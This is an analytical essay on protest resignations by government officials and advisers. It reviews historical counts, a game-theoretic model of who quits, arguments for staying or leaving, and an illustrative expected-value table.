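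In their letter, the seven complained that the administration was neglecting threats to critical computer systems, including those used in elections. They also objected to its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and to President Trump's remarks about the violence at a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville. Their complaints were so broad that no single concession could have satisfied them. Just after they left, the council published a report warning that only dramatic steps could prevent a "9/11-level cyberattack". The members who stayed therefore gave much the same warning about cybersecurity, with the council's authority behind it.

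Australia created the Climate Change Authority by law in 2011 to advise on emissions targets and policy. Two of its members, Clive Hamilton and David Karoly, published a minority report in 2016 because they thought their colleagues' advice was too weak. Even that advice, which included a trading scheme for emissions from power stations, went further than Malcolm Turnbull's government would accept. Hamilton resigned in February 2017 and the economist John Quiggin followed in March, both in protest at the government's climate policy. The government did not change course. The authority survived, and a Labor government elected in 2022 gave it a stronger role in setting targets, but that had more to do with the election than with the resignations.

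*Albert Hirschman's Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Wechsler 2013) describes mass resignations from two US ethics commissions, which were not technical bodies. Most members of the commission in Jackson County, which includes much of Kansas City, resigned in 2009 after county legislators exempted themselves from its oversight. Most members of Kentucky's legislative ethics commission resigned in 1996, along with its executive director. Wechsler, who researched local government ethics, concluded that the Jackson County protest had little effect and that Kentucky's programme simply continued under a respected new director. He gives each case only a sentence or so, so these are one specialist's brief judgements.

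Wechsler thinks such protests fail partly because people do not respect those who quit, and partly because a government has no rival for them to join. A simpler explanation is that none of the five governments needed the people who had left. Each government could carry on with the remaining members, appoint others or drop the work. Britain was an exception for a few weeks in 2010, because ministers wanted to ban mephedrone and had to consult a drugs council that was short of members.

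### How many officials resign in protest

The best-known count is in *Resignation in Protest*, a 1975 book by Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck. It covers people who held US federal posts at the rank of assistant secretary or above, or senior White House posts, between 1900 and 1970, excluding anyone who had probably left because of illness or old age. Of the 389 who resigned by choice, 34 (8.7%) protested in public, according to a review in the Foreign Service Journal (1975). In Britain, 42 of 78 comparable resigners did so.

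Weisband and Franck blamed the difference on what happened to people after they resigned. Only one of the 34 American protesters (3%) later returned to a federal post as senior as the old one, compared with 73 of the 355 who left quietly (21%). In Britain, 45% of protesters and 42% of the rest returned. British ministers who resign usually keep their seats in Parliament, where they can go on arguing, but an American cabinet member who resigns has no such platform.

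Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, doubted that the figures could support this conclusion. A protester might fail to return because the other party had won an election, or because the experience had put them off government. The figures also depend on Weisband and Franck's definition of a protester as someone whose criticism was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable" at any time from six months before resigning to two years afterwards. Shapiro pointed out that Thomas Jefferson, who left George Washington's cabinet in 1793, would count as a quiet resigner, although he went on to lead the opposition party and win the presidency.

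The study left out career civil servants and outside advisers. The penalty it found probably matters much less to advisers, since most of them already have another job. Les King even kept helping the British drugs council with its mephedrone work after he resigned from it.

A newer count, CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, covers the start of Trump's second term. CREW, a watchdog group that often criticises Trump, identified 72 officials who had resigned publicly by about late summer 2025 after being asked to do something they thought was illegal or contrary to their oath of office. Twenty-one of them signed a joint letter when they left the technology unit that had become the US DOGE Service. At least ten more were prosecutors who resigned over an order to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor.

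CREW relied on resignation letters, news reports and other public information, so it missed anyone who left quietly, and it acknowledged that the 72 might be only a fraction of those forced out. Its definition also excludes most advisers, such as Alondra Nelson, who resigned from the National Science Board because the government was ignoring the board, not because anyone had ordered her to break the law. CREW called this level of protest "without known precedent". That may be true, but nobody has counted resignations under earlier administrations in the same way.

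Clark's count of Trump's first term is more useful here because it includes advisers. Clark found 55 full-time federal employees and 87 part-timers who resigned and gave some sign that they disagreed with something Trump had said or done. Most of the part-timers sat on advisory boards or committees. Presidents or their appointees had chosen nearly all of the part-timers, 59 under Obama and 25 under Trump. This count probably misses people on obscure committees too, because Clark compiled it from published lists, news coverage and internet searches. Its definition of protest is also broad, so the total is hard to compare with Weisband and Franck's 34.

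None of the three counts records whether the policy changed, so they cannot provide a success rate. Weisband and Franck argued that a protest resignation benefits the political system by informing public debate, whether or not the policy changes. Shapiro replied that people who resign in protest want to justify themselves and may give the public a slanted account.

### Why moderate officials leave first

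*Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) uses a mathematical model to explain why some US civil servants leave under a president they oppose while others stay. The model has two players, a president and an official. Policies lie along a line, with the existing policy at zero. The official is either a "zealot", who cares about policy and wants to move it to the right, or a "slacker", who cares only about having a job. A friendly president also wants to move policy to the right, though perhaps by a different distance, and a hostile one wants to move it to the left.

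The game lasts two presidential terms, with an election in between. In each term, the president and the official decide how much effort to put into designing a new policy. More effort is a greater burden but makes a workable plan more likely. The president then chooses among the workable plans and the existing policy. An official who dislikes the choice can resign, but a slacker takes over and the policy goes ahead anyway. Resigning gives the official "clean hands", meaning no part in carrying out a policy they detest, but also no say in what happens next term.

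An official therefore resigns if the harm of carrying out the policy now is greater than the expected benefit of still being in office after the election. Under a hostile president, the harm is the same for every official on the right, because policy has moved the same distance away from all of them. But officials who want large changes have much more to gain from a friendly successor than officials who are nearly satisfied with the existing policy, so the moderates resign and the more extreme officials wait.

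For example, suppose that a friendly president would want a policy at 0.75 and has an even chance of winning the next election. In the model, the expected benefit from staying is about 0.06 for an official whose ideal policy is 0.5, and about 0.25 for one whose ideal policy is 1.5. If the hostile president now moves policy to −0.2, either official would lose 0.2 by staying to carry it out, so the first resigns and the second stays.

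A few moderates also stay under a president from their own side who goes further than they would like, hoping to draft something milder if that side wins again. But after several changes of government, agencies in the model end up with committed people at the extremes and others who make little effort.

In the model, presidents always benefit from making policy in the White House, even though this is a poor way to run an agency. The president gets the chosen policy whether or not the official resigns. Even when the two agree completely, a second team makes a workable plan more likely. Officials try less hard when the White House is working on the same problem, but the total effort is still greater. The damage comes later and falls mainly on the next president from the other party, who inherits an agency without its motivated moderates. Cameron and de Figueiredo assume that presidents think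 only about the current term, but argue that even a president who planned further ahead would have little reason to hold back.

The model cannot show whether protest resignations work, because Cameron and de Figueiredo assume the policy always goes ahead. They also leave out any effect of a resignation on public opinion. Their theory is about who leaves. They illustrate it with departures from the State Department and the EPA in 2017 but do not test it.

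### How advisers differ from the officials in the model

Outside advisers do not carry out policy, so they are not complicit in quite the same way as officials who do. They may still feel implicated because the government uses their names, though probably less than an official who has to sign the order. In his resignation letter, published by GMWatch (2010), Wynne noted that advisers give both their time and their names for nothing.

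Waiting for a friendlier government is also harder for advisers than for career civil servants, who have some legal protection and can expect to outlast a president. Members of the EPA's Board of Scientific Counselors served three-year terms, and three administrations in a row have dismissed or declined to renew many of the agency's advisers.

Leaving is less final for advisers than in Cameron and de Figueiredo's model, which assumes that an official who resigns never works on policy again. Several scientists from the EPA's disbanded soot panel returned as advisers or officials under President Biden. They had not resigned, but a friendly government would presumably have welcomed them back if they had. Advisers therefore give up less by leaving, especially if they are unpaid and lose no salary.

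This suggests that advisers will resign in protest more readily than officials. Clark's count fits that prediction, since it includes more part-timers than full-time staff even though the government has far more full-time employees than committee members. News coverage may exaggerate the difference, because journalists can more easily notice a professor or company executive leaving a presidential council than a civil servant leaving a regional office.

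Advisers can also dissent openly while keeping their seats, an option the model omits. Richard Garwin did this over the supersonic airliner. For many advisers, the realistic choice is therefore between resigning and speaking out until the government removes them.

### Does resigning leave worse people behind?

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, argued in January 2026 that protest resignations damage the institutions people leave. At least six federal prosecutors had just resigned over pressure to investigate Renee Good's widow instead of the immigration agent who had killed Good. In Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?*, Tabarrok admired their integrity but wrote that "every principled resignation is an adverse selection", meaning that good people leave and bad people stay.

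The clearest example of advisers being replaced by worse successors comes from India. After the last independent members left the statistical commission, their successors recommended against releasing a consumer spending survey that the government had already decided to withhold. In Britain, by contrast, reputable scientists joined the drugs council after the 2009 resignations, and the council went on to recommend wider access to a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The outcome depends on who makes the appointments and whether good candidates still want the job. If the government is about to replace everyone, as Scott Pruitt was at the EPA in 2017, an adviser cannot prevent it by staying.

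Tabarrok accepted that resigning can be a useful signal. When someone gives up something valuable, others have reason to think the issue is serious. An unpaid adviser gives up less than a career prosecutor, so the signal ought to be weaker, unless the adviser's background makes the protest surprising, as Toshiso Kosako's did in Japan. Even when someone gives up a lot, resigning may achieve nothing. In *Resign or Remain*, Downes, a retired American diplomat, recalls that three Foreign Service officers resigned over the Iraq war in 2003 and "nothing changed".

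Other people must also be able to understand the signal. Yvonne Chiu of the US Naval War College argues in *Exit as Voice*, published in The Strategy Bridge, that senior officers who resign on principle should state their reasons explicitly and repeatedly. Lieutenant General Gregory Newbold retired early in 2002, citing family reasons, and said four years later that he regretted not having publicly opposed the invasion of Iraq at the time. Chiu would reserve resignation for threats to the foundations of the military, because officers who quit over ordinary policy disagreements would weaken civilian control. That concern applies less to outside advisers, who do not command anyone.

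A resignation can also create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Committee members may each have private doubts but assume that the others are content, and one public resignation can show them that they are not alone. Tabarrok's example was Elliot Richardson, the attorney general who resigned in 1973 rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor. His resignation helped start the impeachment inquiry against Nixon. Tabarrok asked "who is there to be called?" and doubted that a resignation could rally people in the same way now.

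The Richardson case also supports the argument for staying. Robert Bork, the third-ranking official in the Justice Department, opposed the dismissal but carried it out. He testified that the department would have been crippled if he had resigned too, and that Richardson had told him to stay. Bork kept the prosecution team working and appointed a new special prosecutor. Shapiro thought this contributed to the success of the Watergate prosecutions. It probably did, although Bork's choice would look much worse if public anger over the resignations had not forced Nixon to make concessions.

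Common knowledge may explain why people who resign together do better than people who leave one at a time. Clark describes how members of one of Trump's business councils agreed on a conference call in August 2017 to disband it, because they thought they would have more impact as a group. But a large group can fail if the government does not want its advice. Ten of the 12 members of the National Park System Advisory Board resigned in January 2018 because the Interior Department would not meet them. Six of the 20 members of the presidential council on HIV and AIDS resigned in June 2017, and Trump dismissed the rest six months later.

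Threats to resign have worked better, at least when the people making them are hard to replace. In 2004 President George W. Bush changed a secret surveillance programme after the leaders of the Justice Department threatened to resign over it. In January 2021 Trump dropped a plan to replace the acting attorney general after other senior appointees threatened to leave. But a threat by one or two people is weaker. Chiu describes how the navy secretary and an admiral threatened to resign in 2019 if Trump let a navy commando keep his insignia after a conviction for posing with a corpse. Neither resigned, the commando kept the insignia, and the secretary lost his job.

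Another reply to Tabarrok is that staying makes people complicit, a danger he recognised himself. He thought most people are ready to refuse one big demand but not a long series of small ones. Clark cites Erica Newland, a Justice Department lawyer who tried to make Trump's executive orders less harmful by narrowing them. She later concluded that her work had mostly helped the orders survive in court.

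Advisers face a milder version of this problem, because a government can use their disagreement. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued against escalating the Vietnam War in the 1960s. His colleagues came to treat him as the official dissenter and would hear him out before going ahead. James Thomson, quoted in the Foreign Service Journal review, recalled that Ball felt good for having spoken and the others felt good for having listened. Ball defended himself by saying that Vietnam took up perhaps 5% of his time. An adviser whose committee handles many subjects could reasonably make the same defence.

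The last reply, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is that results don't settle the matter. Some utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, regard the wish for clean hands as self-indulgent. Williams answered that people have deep commitments, and that a theory that requires them to set these aside whenever doing so would produce better results is wrong about what it is to live by them. His best-known example, from 1973, is George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and work faster. Tabarrok makes the same argument about who gets the seat, and Williams thought it was not enough to show that George ought to accept.

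Williams's reply can justify an individual's decision to resign, but gives no reason to expect the policy to change. Tabarrok advised people to ask what they could block, document or escalate by staying, and to decide in advance what they would refuse to do. He judged that staying and objecting would do more good in early 2026 than leaving.

### How the public reacts

No published experiment seems to have tested how the public reacts when a government adviser resigns in protest. Researchers could easily run one by showing people the same disputed policy and telling one group that an adviser had resigned over it, a second that an adviser had criticised it but stayed, and a third nothing about advisers. The difference between the first two groups would show what the resignation itself added.

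The nearest evidence is about other kinds of event, such as ministerial resignations. *The corrective effect of ministerial resignations on government popularity* (Dewan and Dowding, 2005) found, as its title indicates, that resignations can help a government recover popularity. That is plausible when a minister in trouble leaves, because the departure removes the problem. It may not hold for advisers who resign in protest, because they are trying to draw attention to a problem.

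A more relevant study, by the political scientist Eric Schickler and a colleague, examined more than 3,500 investigative hearings in the US Congress over half a century and found that the president's approval rating fell as hearings increased. Their survey experiment also found that accusations of misconduct had more influence when they came from a congressional committee. So an adviser's complaint may matter more once legislators take it up, as two House committees did with the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm soon after three advisers resigned. An adviser who stays can also testify, as Garwin did.

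### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation with invented numbers can represent the arguments for staying and leaving. Suppose an adviser has two years left on a committee that considers four decisions a year, and that each good decision the adviser brings about is worth 1.

On each of the eight decisions, the adviser has a 5% chance of changing a bad outcome into a good one, so staying is worth 8 × 0.05 = 0.40. But the adviser's name also makes the government's choices look more respectable. Suppose that on each decision this has a 2% chance of letting a bad policy survive when it would otherwise have failed. That reduces the value of staying by 8 × 0.02 = 0.16, to 0.24.

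Now suppose the adviser is thinking of resigning over a past decision that matters five times as much as an ordinary one. There is a 20% chance that an outside decision-maker, such as a court or legislature, will reverse it. One in ten of those reversals would happen only because of the resignation. Leaving is therefore worth 0.20 × 0.10 × 5 = 0.10, and the adviser should stay.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

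| Assumption changed | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.10 | Stay |
| Influence on each decision falls from 5% to 3% | 0.08 | 0.10 | Leave |
| Legitimacy cost of each decision rises from 2% to 4% | 0.08 | 0.10 | Leave |
| Chance that an outside decision-maker acts rises from 20% to 50% | 0.24 | 0.25 | Leave |
| Resignation is decisive in three such cases in ten, not one | 0.24 | 0.30 | Leave |
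| Government will dismiss the adviser after two more decisions | 0.06 | 0.10 | Leave |
| Successor would do as much harm as the adviser does good | 0.64 | 0.10 | Stay |

With these numbers, the answer is most sensitive to the adviser's influence. It changes from staying to resigning if the chance of changing a decision drops by a third, to below about 3.3%. For the same change, the legitimacy cost would have to nearly double, to about 3.8%, or the chance that an outside decision-maker acts would have to more than double, to 48%. Different starting numbers would give different thresholds, but influence and legitimacy always matter a great deal, because the value of staying depends on the gap between them and on how many decisions remain.

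Advisers have trouble judging their influence. Frequent agreement between an agency and its committee is a poor guide, as the Food and Drug Administration's record showed. A better guide is whether officials have ever changed a plan after the committee objected. Advisers may also overestimate their own importance, as Primack and von Hippel warned in the 1970s.

A high chance that an outside decision-maker will act is not enough to justify leaving. Medicare was probably going to restrict payment for Aduhelm whether or not anyone resigned. Even if an outside decision-maker is certain to act, leaving is worth just 0.10 when the resignation is decisive in only one case in fifty. Most of the successful cases look more like Aduhelm than like the 2022 protest at Axon, where the resignations very likely contributed to the outcome.

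The last row of the table is Tabarrok's argument. It assumes that the adviser's successor would have a 5% chance of turning a good decision into a bad one, which doubles the effect of staying from 5% to 10% per decision. If the adviser expects a competent successor, the effect of staying is smaller, because the successor would do much of the good the adviser could have done.

Open dissent can improve the case for staying, because an adviser who objects publicly lends the government less respectability. If that halves the harm from lending legitimacy to 1% per decision, staying is worth 0.32 instead of 0.24. But dissent may also lead the government to dismiss the adviser sooner. In this example, if the dismissal came after two more decisions, staying would be worth only 0.08, slightly less than leaving. However, a dismissal can attract as much attention as a resignation, as David Nutt's did,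 so the adviser might not lose much by waiting for it.
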